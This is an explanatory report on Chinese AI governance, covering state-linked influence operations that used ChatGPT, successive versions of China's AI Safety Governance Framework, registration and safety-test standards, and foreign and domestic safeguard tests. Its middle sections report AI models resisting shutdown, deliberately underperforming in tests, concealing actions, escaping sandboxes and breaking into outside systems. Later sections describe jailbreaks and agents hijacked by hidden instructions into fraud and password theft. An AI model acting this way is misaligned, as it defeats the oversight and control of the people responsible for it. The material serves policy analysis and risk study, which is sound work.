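Taiwanese police had handled 251 cases of election disinformation by 16 November 2026, and 145 of these involved a total of 193 Taiwanese suspects, according to The Straits Times' *Tackling doubt and distrust* (2026). A senior police official said it was hard to determine whether the material came from China because the culprits hid their locations. Some suspects may have repeated Chinese material, but others may simply have wanted to hurt a local candidate. The case numbers therefore don't measure how much of Taiwan's election disinformation is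 Chinese.

### Why few people read the posts

A new account has few followers, however well its posts are written. In one Russian operation, OpenAI found that a single prompt had produced seven posts for X. One of them, from an account with more than 600,000 followers, received over 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, received 57. The Chinese operators mostly used accounts with few followers.

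Platforms also remove many accounts before they gain an audience. According to the user who reported on the campaign against Takaichi, platforms took down almost 200 of its accounts within days. The campaign's first hashtag was unidiomatic Japanese, and the operators seem to have replaced it with a more natural version in November.

Methods that work inside China are less effective abroad. A Chinese office can have critical posts deleted and fill the discussion with its own, but on X it usually cannot delete anything, so its comments have to compete with everyone else's. Some offices may also care more about how much they post than about how many people read it. According to the status reports that OpenAI saw, one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them, less than 0.3 per cent, had drawn over 300 shares or comments. Staff can still present 50,000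 posts to a superior as an achievement.

Covert operations can be much more effective than this. In October 2026 OpenAI exposed the Russian campaign that, as mentioned above, claimed credit it had not earned. The campaign had set up a fake think-tank in Latin America and hired local people who did not know whom they were working for. CNA reports that politicians in several countries probably commented publicly as a result. OpenAI rated this campaign at level five on a six-level scale of impact, and the two Chinese ones from June at level one. Chinese operators could copy the Russian method, though it takes more money and effort than posting comments.

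### What low engagement can hide

Some operations have a single target. The ChatGPT user described how operators had provoked Hui Bo, a government critic with about 11,000 followers on X, and then reported his angry replies thousands of times for breaking the platform's rules. The operators also claimed to have made dozens of copies of his account. OpenAI could not confirm that the reports were sent, but by late November 2025 X had restricted Hui's account, and several of the copies ranked above it in search results. A campaign like this can succeed even if the public never reads the posts.

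Other tactics were more personal. Operators reportedly spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for Jie Lijian, a dissident who was still alive. In another case, according to the user, they posed as American immigration officials and warned a dissident that his or her public statements had broken the law, a tactic that can work without reaching a wide audience.

The effect of an influence operation also depends on timing. If China blockaded Taiwan, a false report that the power grid had failed might cause panic buying within an hour, long before officials could correct it. Ohlberg warns that even simple networks can flood a discussion at a sensitive moment. Operators can also build an audience in advance. Austin Wang, the political scientist whose team found the AI prompt, says that Chinese content farms usually write about subjects such as health but switch to political messages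 when needed. Average engagement in a quiet month is therefore a poor guide to how many people such a site could reach in a crisis.

Taken too far, this argument can make any operation seem dangerous, even one that nobody reads. It needs evidence of effects on the intended targets, for instance that a dissident stopped posting or that a rumour led people to act. The ChatGPT user claimed successes of this kind, but several of the named targets, including Hui, still had active accounts at the end of November 2025. For now, there is better evidence that these campaigns harm individual critics than that they change public opinion.

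### Beijing's denials and complaints

Beijing has denied interfering in Taiwanese elections or spreading disinformation, according to The Straits Times. Chinese officials usually describe their country as the victim. In October 2025, for instance, police in Xiamen offered rewards for information on 18 Taiwanese officers they accused of psychological warfare.

Other governments also run influence operations. Reuters reported in 2024 that the American military had used fake accounts in the Philippines to discredit China's Covid vaccine. This supports Beijing's complaint that it is a target, but it is not evidence against the findings on Chinese operations.

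### Which Chinese rules apply

If a contractor in China uses a private copy of Qwen to make a meme about a Japanese politician and posts it on X, the interim measures on generative AI do not apply, because a private copy is not a public service. A public Chinese app would have to add a hidden label to the meme, but Chinese rules do not oblige X to look for that label.

The Cybersecurity Law covers the use of networks inside China, so it can apply to the contractor even if all the readers are Japanese. It bans false information that disrupts social order, but Chinese police would probably take that to mean order in China, which a smear against a Japanese politician hardly threatens. The website with dissidents' personal details, however, would seem to break the law's privacy rule wherever its readers live.

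The Criminal Law's provision on false disaster and emergency reports would not cover most political smears. A false report of a blackout in Taiwan would be more awkward for Beijing, because it regards Taiwan as part of China and would find it hard to argue that panic there does not disturb public order in China.

China also forbids people to use unauthorised virtual private networks, which the operators in OpenAI's June report used to reach ChatGPT. An ordinary user can be fined for using one, but a government office can get permission for itself or its contractor.

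### When the sponsor is also the regulator

The known penalties for these operations came from outside China. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts, and platforms removed many of the fake profiles. In 2023 the US Department of Justice charged Chinese police officers over a campaign to harass dissidents, though it cannot try them while they stay in China. Neither OpenAI nor Ohlberg mentions a Chinese penalty against a state-linked operator for deceiving foreigners. Chinese authorities may have disciplined someone privately, but a secret penalty would do little to deter other operators.

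If OpenAI and Meta are right that Chinese police run these operations, the police would have to investigate their own colleagues. The CAC is in no better position to act, because it is a Party body and the operations serve the Party's aims. The dissidents who suffer most cannot expect help from a Chinese court or newspaper, because the Party wants to silence them.

Beijing has the means to stop much of this work. The central government could forbid local offices to buy fake foreign accounts and could check their contracts, without a new AI law or a way to detect AI-generated text. It would have less control over contractors that also work for private clients, and secret military or intelligence units would probably be exempt. But provincial and city offices are important customers, and Beijing can discipline them.

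## How does Chinese policy describe extreme risks from future AI?

Chinese policy documents describe two main ways AI could cause a catastrophe. People could use it to make weapons of mass destruction, or an AI system could escape human control, gather resources and copy itself. TC260 recognises both dangers in its AI Safety Governance Framework, according to Zhang and colleagues' *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The committee's view has changed over the framework's three versions.

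### From version 1.0 to version 3.0

In version 1.0, TC260 wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power. Such a system might compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

A year later, in version 2.0, TC260 added that this could follow a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. The first model to show dangerous behaviour after such a leap might already be hard to stop, whereas testers can hope to see a weak form of the behaviour first if AI improves gradually. TC260 also adopted a new principle on preventing loss of control. An expert commentary on the CAC's website explained that the principle concerned threats to human survival, and mentioned a scenario of "AI breaking loose".

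Version 2.0 also says more about weapons. According to Sheehan and Singer, TC260 warned that extremists could learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from AI systems that look up documents before answering. One of its remedies was to keep sensitive material on these weapons out of the training data. This would help, but a model that can search outside documents may still find what its developer left out.

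By version 3.0, TC260 described some of these dangers as already present. It wrote in the preface that AI had begun to improve itself at an accelerating rate, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of this progress would go beyond what humans can foresee and control. An AI that writes and tests code can speed up work on its successor, which can then help even more with the next model. This would leave developers less and less time to examine each model before a better one replaced it.

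Besides resistance to shutdown, TC260 described models that detected they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. It also described models that broke out of a test environment to raise their scores and entered real systems outside it. The second behaviour resembles the July 2026 intrusion, in which escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

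Cyberattack also has its own heading in version 3.0. TC260 warned that attackers can now order a complex attack in ordinary language, and that an agent might start an attack by itself while pursuing a legitimate goal.

| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Future AI might gather resources, copy itself and seek power | The same, after a sudden leap in intelligence | Accelerating self-improvement; reports of models that resist shutdown, hide ability and enter outside systems |
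| Weapons and cyberattack | Less detail on catastrophic misuse | Extremists might gain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles | Cyberattacks ordered in plain language or started by agents |
| Remedies | No separate principle on loss of control | Removal of dangerous training data; circuit breakers; final decisions by humans | Limited permissions for agents; human approval of risky actions; early warning and emergency response |

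The incidents in version 3.0 reveal a weakness in "one-click control", one of version 2.0's remedies for extreme situations. A model that can rewrite its shutdown script might also disable a stop button that runs on the same computer. The button would have to work through something the model cannot reach, such as the power supply. A model that hides its abilities is harder to deal with, because a regulator might approve a dangerous model that deliberately did badly in its tests. TC260 acknowledged that such behaviour casts doubt on safety evaluations.

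An appendix to version 3.0 has a more practical remedy for agents, which the South Korean news site OhmyNews compares to personnel management. Each agent receives its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a human approves its high-risk actions, and the operator cancels its credentials when retiring the agent. These controls could limit the damage even if nobody noticed that the agent was misbehaving. A criminal running a private copy of an open-weight model could skip these steps, just as they could leave out labels.

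### The three classes of risk

TC260 sorts AI risks into three classes by where they come from:

- Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology, including models, algorithms, data and computing equipment. An example is a model that ignores a shutdown order.
- Application risks arise when people or organisations put AI to use. An example is a criminal who automates a cyberattack.
- Derivative risks are wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics. TC260 also places AI's escape from human control here.

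The framework therefore spreads loss of control across its inherent, application and derivative risk categories. If a model hid its ability from testers, that would be an inherent risk. If an agent built on the model then attacked an outside network, that would be an application risk, and if nobody could stop the agent any more, it would be a derivative risk. The division helps assign work, since a developer can correct a model and the company that deploys it can restrict its permissions, but it is less clear who would be responsible for an AI that had already escaped the control of both.

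### How the grading works

Version 2.0 of the framework introduced principles for grading risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a European guide to Chinese standards, counts this among the version's most significant changes. In version 3.0, TC260 again bases the grade on the scenario in which people use the AI, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. Regulators and companies should then take measures that match the grade. OhmyNews reports that the system has five levels, with more detailed rules for each industry.

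Suppose a cinema uses a model to recommend films, and a hospital uses the same model to decide how much medicine patients receive. The level of intelligence is the same, but the hospital's use deserves a higher grade because a mistake could kill someone. If a thousand hospitals adopted the system, the grade should rise again, because one flaw could harm patients in all of them.

The method works less well for a powerful model that only its developer uses, yet accelerating self-improvement would probably begin in a developer's own laboratory. Such a model may have no public application and very few users, so it could get a low grade on two of the three factors. It would get a high overall grade only if intelligence counted heavily enough on its own. OhmyNews notes that the American debate, by contrast, concentrates on how powerful a model is.

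The grades also depend on good tests. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, told state television that China still needs regular professional tests to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards. Without these tests, a company could follow the grading principles and still assign the wrong grade.

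### Xi Jinping on human control

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). He also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control".

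Most of this list was already in the Party leadership's 2025 directions, which TC260 also echoed in version 3.0. In the preface, TC260 promised to seek answers to four "questions of the times", which appear to come from the same speech. People's Daily recalled in November that Xi had asked in the speech how people should live with machines that begin to think and how to ensure safety when algorithms take part in decisions.

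The repetition shows that officials can now discuss loss of control without going beyond the Party line, but not how much Xi would sacrifice to prevent it. He did not say which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release, or who could order a developer to stop.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

State security minister Chen Yixin described the dangers differently. On 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 released version 3.0, he published an essay in China Cyberspace, a magazine run by the CAC. Lianhe Zaobao and the Chinese financial site JRJ reproduced long passages from it. Chen listed six risks:

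- Political security: hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and threaten China's political system.
- Cyberattack: AI makes it cheaper to find software flaws and exploit them, and attacks turn into contests of AI against AI.
- Espionage and leaks: foreign agencies collect data with AI, while careless Chinese users enter sensitive information into foreign products.
- Technological monopoly: leading countries use export restrictions, standards and closed software to hold others back.
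- Social governance: opaque algorithms and contaminated data worsen existing prejudices, and nobody knows who is responsible for an automated decision.
- War: the side with better algorithms for sensing, judgement and strikes gains the advantage.

The six do not include loss of human control. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* observes that Chen sees AI mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and rivalry. In most of his examples, the danger comes from China's opponents using AI that works as they intend.

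As remedies, Chen called for stronger Party leadership, a platform for supervising AI safety and better early warning, but also for more research into chips and other core technologies. His point about war is an argument for faster military development, because a country that believes algorithms will decide battles has a strong reason to improve its own algorithms.

Chen runs an intelligence service and his list matches its responsibilities, so his essay is not evidence that Beijing dismisses loss of control. Officials closer to the technology have different worries. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape sandboxes and attack real systems, according to the version of the same Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

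### A think tank's medium-to-low priority

In a report of 24 November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, tried to rank AI risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how far the technology has developed. CAICT helps write national standards and tests AI models, so regulators take its opinion seriously. AI Safety in China summarises the ranking.

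| Priority | Type of risk | Severity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Serious risks that already appear in current systems | High | High |
| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Relatively low | High |
| Medium-low | Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence | Very high | Low in the near term |
| Low | Uses that are still at the proof-of-concept stage | Not given | Not given |

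Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical system that could match people at most intellectual tasks. CAICT ranked loss of control over AGI below data leaks because it considered the technology immature and the danger unlikely to arise soon. It still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

A regulator with few staff has to deal with some problems before others, and data leaks already harm people. But severity can outweigh a low probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills a billion people amounts to a million expected deaths. Defenders of CAICT's ranking could answer that nobody can calculate such a probability, and that an invented number should not decide how a government spends its money. The stronger objection to the ranking is that if reliable controls take ten years to develop, regulators cannot wait until the danger is near.

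CAICT also made its ranking before several of the incidents that worried officials in 2026, including the Hugging Face intrusion and Kimi K3's escape from a British sandbox. Both incidents make it harder to treat disobedient models as a distant problem, although neither was a loss of control over AGI.

The academy put much more effort into a danger it could measure, the use of coding models to produce attack code. It tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, and rated nine medium risk and two high risk. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts. The report does not discuss nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, which surprised AI Safety in China because the academy's president had spoken publicly about the importance of these risks.

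### What Chinese experts think

Some of China's best-known scientists are far more worried than CAICT. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction in both the short and the long term. That year he also signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. On a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, Zeng said there was no practical scientific way to keep superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from posing a catastrophic risk.

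The computer scientist Andrew Yao has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. He and Zeng both help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes.

MIRI, an American research group that campaigns for international limits on advanced AI, collected these statements to show that China is willing to cooperate. It had no reason to include scientists who think the danger is exaggerated, so its list is weak evidence of how common such fears are among Chinese researchers.

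Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the State Council, China's cabinet, to have the power to suspend the development of AI that threatens human survival. He would limit this power with strict conditions to prevent abuse. Zhou concedes that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a general AI law.

Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, used the Chernobyl nuclear accident as a metaphor for an AI disaster. Weng argued that researchers had treated AI too much like an ordinary social risk, and proposed planning for the worst case with safety thresholds and backup systems. His article is not official policy, but its publication suggests that people close to the Party can discuss an AI catastrophe openly.

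Other experts worry more about misuse. Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, fears that terrorists could remove a model's safeguards and use it to reconstruct dangerous biological materials. She points out that the Biological Weapons Convention has no binding verification system, so a secret programme would be hard to detect with or without AI.

Experts at the other end of the range regard AI safety as a manageable engineering problem. In the preface to its January 2026 research report, CAICT compared the growth of the AI industry to a flywheel and argued that companies should build a "safety core" into it. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft version 3.0, called for a similar approach on state television, in which tests change as the technology does, companies assess themselves, outside bodies verify the results and regulators make spot checks.

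Some experiments have supported the calmer view. In late 2025, researchers at Shanghai AI Lab and two other institutions tested seven frontier models on realistic hacking tasks. The models managed some simple attacks, but none got past real defences such as web firewalls, and the researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a significant threat. That conclusion already looks outdated after the break-ins of the following summer. Engineers may still be able to manage the problem, but a reassuring test result may be valid for only a few months.

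Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and rank them. Similarly, Zeng and CAICT both accept that AI could escape control with terrible results, but they disagree about how soon regulators need to act.

### Is the concern real?

There is good reason to suspect that talk of extreme risk serves Chinese diplomacy. TC260 states in its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) that it wrote the framework to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, Beijing's proposal for international AI rules. On 15 September 2026, one day after the release of version 3.0 and shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, the foreign ministry cited the new version as evidence that China takes safety seriously, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders'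 Warnings* (2026).

Some passages in version 3.0 have little to do with preventing a disaster. TC260 used the document to criticize American policy, listing disruption of chip and software supplies by export controls among the inherent risks of AI, although a trade restriction is not a flaw in the technology. OhmyNews reports that an appendix on trustworthy AI also includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides.

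Warning of AI's dangers can also help the government justify more monitoring at home of what people write with AI, and version 3.0 includes ideological security beside the technical risks. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the yearly updates also help the CAC keep its influence over AI policy.

The framework is probably meant at least partly for a domestic audience. Sheehan and Singer judged that this was the main audience for version 2.0, which TC260 released during China's cybersecurity week rather than at the UN meetings a week later. The framework has also led to work on standards. TC260 produced a draft plan for technical standards within four months of version 1.0, and invited organisations to help write a formal standard on risk grading ten days after version 2.0.

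Open-weight models are among China's most successful AI exports, but TC260 also warned in version 2.0 that they would make it easier for criminals to train malicious models. The committee would have had little reason to include this warning if it were writing propaganda.

Sheehan and Singer point out that if AI escaped human control, it would escape the Party's control too. Even an official who cares only about keeping the Party in power would therefore have reason to fear it.

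The evidence for real concern is strongest among technical advisers. In November 2025 a committee of about 40 Chinese and foreign experts at the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, proposed emergency plans that included halting dangerous experiments. The official summaries of the conference's main sessions hardly mentioned AI and did not mention its safety. Xi's speech the following July gave the subject much more political weight. Even so, TC260 called promoting innovation the "first priority" in version 3.0, and Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that Beijing has rejected American calls to slow down.

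A decision to give up something valuable for safety would be better evidence that the Chinese government is worried about extreme risks than more official warnings, which a cynical government could also publish. Suppose a leading Chinese company developed a model that passed every test for political content but disabled its shutdown script in a safety test. If the CAC blocked the model's release while American rivals moved ahead, the decision would be hard to explain as diplomacy or censorship. The chatbot delays of 2023 are weaker evidence because the rules the CAC was finishing dealt largely with content.

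Publishing the details of an embarrassing case would also have serious drawbacks. TC260 named no models in version 3.0, so no Chinese company had to answer for the incidents in it. An official investigation of Kimi K3 would show whether regulators are as interested in the failures of Chinese models as in the dangers of American ones.

Rules for models that are never released to the public would be the clearest evidence that Chinese regulators fear losing control of AI. If regulators began testing these models for self-copying and hidden abilities, that fear would be the most likely reason. Censorship would not explain the tests, because a model that stays inside a laboratory cannot spread political rumours. Impressing foreign diplomats would also be an unlikely motive, because they would probably never hear of the tests.

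## What must Chinese developers do to make powerful models safe?

A Chinese company must satisfy the CAC before it offers a generative AI service to the public. The official tests mostly check for unlawful or offensive answers. Regulators do not yet require developers to find out whether a model could escape its operators' control or help someone make a biological weapon. Several leading companies have voluntarily promised to look for such dangers, but they publish little about what they find.

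### How registration works

Article 17 of China's interim measures on generative AI covers services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which in practice includes nearly every chatbot and image generator open to the public. The measures give few details of the procedure these services must follow. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* pieces it together from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. The lawyers said the process kept changing, so some details may be out of date.

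The start-up first enters its algorithm in a registry created in 2022. This step is largely a formality, and the rules for recommendation algorithms let companies complete it up to ten working days after launch.

Public chatbots then go through a much stricter procedure. The start-up submits its user agreement, its rules for data labellers, a list of blocked keywords, a set of test questions and a report on its own safety assessment. It also opens test accounts for the provincial internet office, so that officials can question the chatbot before the public does. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced this testing.

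If the testers dislike the answers, the start-up adjusts the model and they test it again until they are satisfied. It is unclear who makes the decision. Some of Bit Wise's sources said that provincial offices run their own tests, while others said that these offices only forward the documents to the central CAC. Both may be right if practice differs between provinces.

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang has written that many companies only need to register their assessments with a local office. Matt Sheehan found that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model, which made registration work like licensing. Bit Wise's account supports Sheehan, at least for public chatbots. No company formally fails, but one that cannot satisfy the testers may have to keep revising its model for a long time. The CAC publishes only successful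 registrations, so outsiders do not know how many models it has held back.

Many models have passed the CAC's registration procedure. Bit Wise lists 190 registered models as of August 2024. China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) reports 346 services by the end of March 2025, including DeepSeek's, and MLex reports 439 three months later. One lawyer said that the CAC was struggling with the volume and might reserve the full procedure for high-risk models. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the procedure and reduce companies' costs.

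The start-up can take an easier route, through the local internet office, if it builds its app on a model that another company has already registered. This route had been used for 233 apps and functions by June 2025, and for 598 a year later, according to *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* by AppInChina, a company that sells help with such paperwork. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* warns that a developer who changes the model's weights (its parameters) or its safety layer will more likely need the full procedure. This distinction is sensible because retraining a model can weaken the safeguards that officials tested.

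The CAC appears to stay in contact with companies after launch, much as it does with social media platforms. When a company makes an important update, it must reassess the model's safety under the national standard for generative AI services. But the company does this assessment itself, so the public may be using a much more capable model than the one officials tested.

### A test that allows 100 bad answers

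The rules for the safety assessment are in the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), recommended standard GB/T 45654-2025. It sorts 31 risks into five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, gender, age, health | 50 |
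| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, defamation, harm to health | 20 |
| Failings in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

The first four groups contain 29 risks, which the standard calls "illegal and unhealthy information". The other two risks concern accuracy and usefulness. No category is specifically about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or loss of control. A question about making a nerve agent could come under terrorism or national security, but a company can meet the minimum numbers of test questions without including one.

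To test the model, the company draws at least 1,000 questions from its bank of 2,000 or more and has people check the answers. It then repeats the test, using software to check them. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

Every bad answer counts the same, whether it is a rude remark about someone's age or advice for a terrorist. Suppose the bank has 2,000 questions, including the minimum of 50 on terrorism. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of the terrorism questions. A model that gave a dangerous answer to all 25 and handled everything else well would score 97.5 per cent.

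A second test covers questions that the model should refuse. The company needs at least 500 of these, with at least 20 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, and draws a sample of 300. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the sample, or 285 questions. If the company had only the minimum 500 questions, 20 of them on terrorism, the sample would contain about 12 terrorism questions. A model that answered all 12 and refused the other 288 would score 96 per cent and pass again.

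A third test discourages companies from making a model that refuses everything. It uses at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes. The model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of them. The 90 per cent threshold is in the main text of the standard, while the thresholds for refusals are in an appendix of reference methods.

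The rules may be stricter in practice than the 90 per cent threshold suggests. Officials ask their own questions through the test accounts and can insist on better results. The threshold also applies to the model's raw output, before the company's filters remove anything. The appendix recommends a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, which can help catch bad answers the model still produces. But someone who downloads an open-weight model gets its output without the company's filters. Companies also write their own question banks for the self-assessment, and have a reason to avoid questions their model would get wrong.

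The rules for training data have a similar emphasis. A company may not use a source if more than 5 per cent of a sample contains any of the 29 kinds of illegal and unhealthy information. This check would exclude a collection of pornography but probably not a collection of virology papers, even if some explained how to make a virus more dangerous. Other requirements could help against extreme risks. Developers must check their models for backdoors, monitor users' inputs for attacks and keep the training system separate from the one that serves the public.

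Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington policy institute, takes a harsher view. In *Red Lines* (2026), he argues that China's AI rules are an instrument of political control and "not about safety in the Western sense". The eight risks under socialist values support his claim, but a European regulator would recognise many of the others, including discrimination and breaches of privacy. Remler recommends a tougher American response to Chinese AI and says less in favour of the parts of the system that protect Chinese users.

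Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek must follow the standard and are also listed among its drafters, alongside universities and state institutes. The companies know better than most officials what a developer can test, but they also benefit from thresholds their models can already meet.

### Newer rules for agents and emergencies

Tests of a chatbot's answers are a poor way to judge an AI agent, because an agent can do harm without writing anything offensive. An agent that manages a company's invoices might pay a criminal and politely report that the job is done.

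The May 2026 policy on agents addresses this kind of failure. According to The Standard, it lists "operational loss of control" among the risks, and developers have to get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking an agent's improper actions, and at recovering from them. Users should be told what an agent decides by itself, and should keep the final decision. In the invoice example, the developer would need a way to notice the unusual payment, stop it and restore the accounts.

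Such a general duty is difficult to enforce. A developer that took a week to notice the payment could say it had improved because it used to take a month. Regulators are now drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which could set deadlines and tests. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters that the standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

The safety benchmark that the industry ministry began building in July 2026 may add less. It will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, according to Chen. Its designers plan to test 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in GB/T 45654-2025, so the two lists probably overlap substantially. One improvement is that testers will give models many unusual inputs and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards). The ministry's research centre was still recruiting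 companies and experts when it announced the project.

China also has guidance on what to do when something goes wrong. TC260 issued emergency response guidelines for generative AI services in September 2025. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, explain that the guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. They divide the work into four phases:

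- Prevention and preparedness: the company plans for an incident before one happens.
- Monitoring and early warning: it watches the model's inputs and outputs, preferably with automatic tools.
- Response and rescue: it acts quickly to contain the incident.
- Recovery and reconstruction: it repairs the damage and reviews its own conduct.

The covered incidents include AI-generated cyberattacks and model tampering. The phases come from the law China uses for floods and epidemics. The national emergency plan of February 2025 mentions AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

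This system is better suited to a hacked chatbot than to a model that has already copied itself to computers abroad. Zhang and colleagues want preventive measures, which they compare to fire-resistant buildings, as opposed to fire escapes, which only limit the losses. They acknowledge that Chinese regulations already require companies to report incidents, but find that measures to reduce catastrophic risk during development are still immature.

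They propose requiring developers to adopt frontier safety policies, in which a company decides in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for, what results would cause alarm and what it would then do. Deciding in advance is useful because a company that finds a dangerous ability a week before launch will be tempted to explain it away. California already requires large developers to publish such policies, and to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

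### What companies have promised

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed the safety commitments of December 2024. They promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards and fix the weaknesses they found. A version from July 2025 added a promise to assess AI misuse in "frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. Five of its signatories had not signed the first version.

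Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 as a model for other developers. It sets "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings, and "red lines", which mark unacceptable risks in areas such as cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control.

Suppose a developer found that its new model did unusually well on tests of hazardous biological knowledge. If the model approached a yellow line, the developer would add protections and get more oversight before continuing. If the model made it substantially easier to obtain and spread a harmful organism, it would cross a red line, and the developer might have to restrict the release or stop development. The framework recommends that developers predict a model's abilities before training it and test them before and after release, but many of the tests in the national standard begin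 only when there is a finished model to question.

Companies do not have to use the framework, however, and outsiders can seldom check what they do instead. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves and attack computer systems, but did not publish the results. Its public guidance on agents recommends limiting permissions, isolating complex tasks and requiring human approval for important actions, according to Mint. Alibaba and Tencent have also published safety principles. These documents describe good practice, but without test results a reader cannot tell whether a particular model is safe.

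| Measure | Status | Treatment of extreme risks |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Binding for public services | No separate test known |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended; supports registration | No separate category |
| Policy on agents, May 2026 | Government policy with general duties | Covers "operational loss of control" |
| Agent safety standard | Will be mandatory; still a draft | Not yet settled |
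| Industry ministry's benchmark | Under construction in July 2026 | Not among its six subjects |
| Emergency response guidelines | Recommended | Cover AI-generated cyberattacks |
| Company safety commitments | Voluntary | Mention misuse in frontier fields |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Sets yellow and red lines |

### Do the safeguards hold?

Much of the published evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Department of Commerce. In 2025 it tested three DeepSeek models, V3.1, R1 and R1-0528, against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks and ran DeepSeek's weights locally, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The results therefore describe the downloadable models, without any filters DeepSeek adds to its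 own app.

NIST, CAISI's parent institute, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also tested whether hidden instructions could divert agents from their task. Agents based on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as those based on the American models. In the simulation, some of the DeepSeek agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software or stole passwords.

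CAISI has an interest in the outcome. It produced the report under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which requires federal evaluations of foreign AI, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. The report also discussed DeepSeek's prices and political bias, so it was partly an argument for buying American models. This is a reason to seek confirmation from testers with other interests.

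Some of the evidence of weak safeguards comes from China. CAICT works under the ministry that promotes the industry, so it has no obvious reason to embarrass Chinese developers. Yet the 15 open-source coding models it tested in 2025 rejected fewer than 40 per cent of advanced prompt attacks. AI Safety in China reports that they resisted only 53.7 per cent of requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes. When non-experts asked for attack code, 9.5 per cent of the outputs could cause real harm without any changes.

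Nine of the models belonged to Alibaba's Qwen family, four to Z.AI's GLM and two to DeepSeek, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Most of the reported results were anonymous, so a hospital or bank choosing a coding model would learn that two of the 15 were high risk, but perhaps not which two. CAICT did not test American models alongside the Chinese ones, so its results support CAISI's finding of weak safeguards but not the size of the gap.

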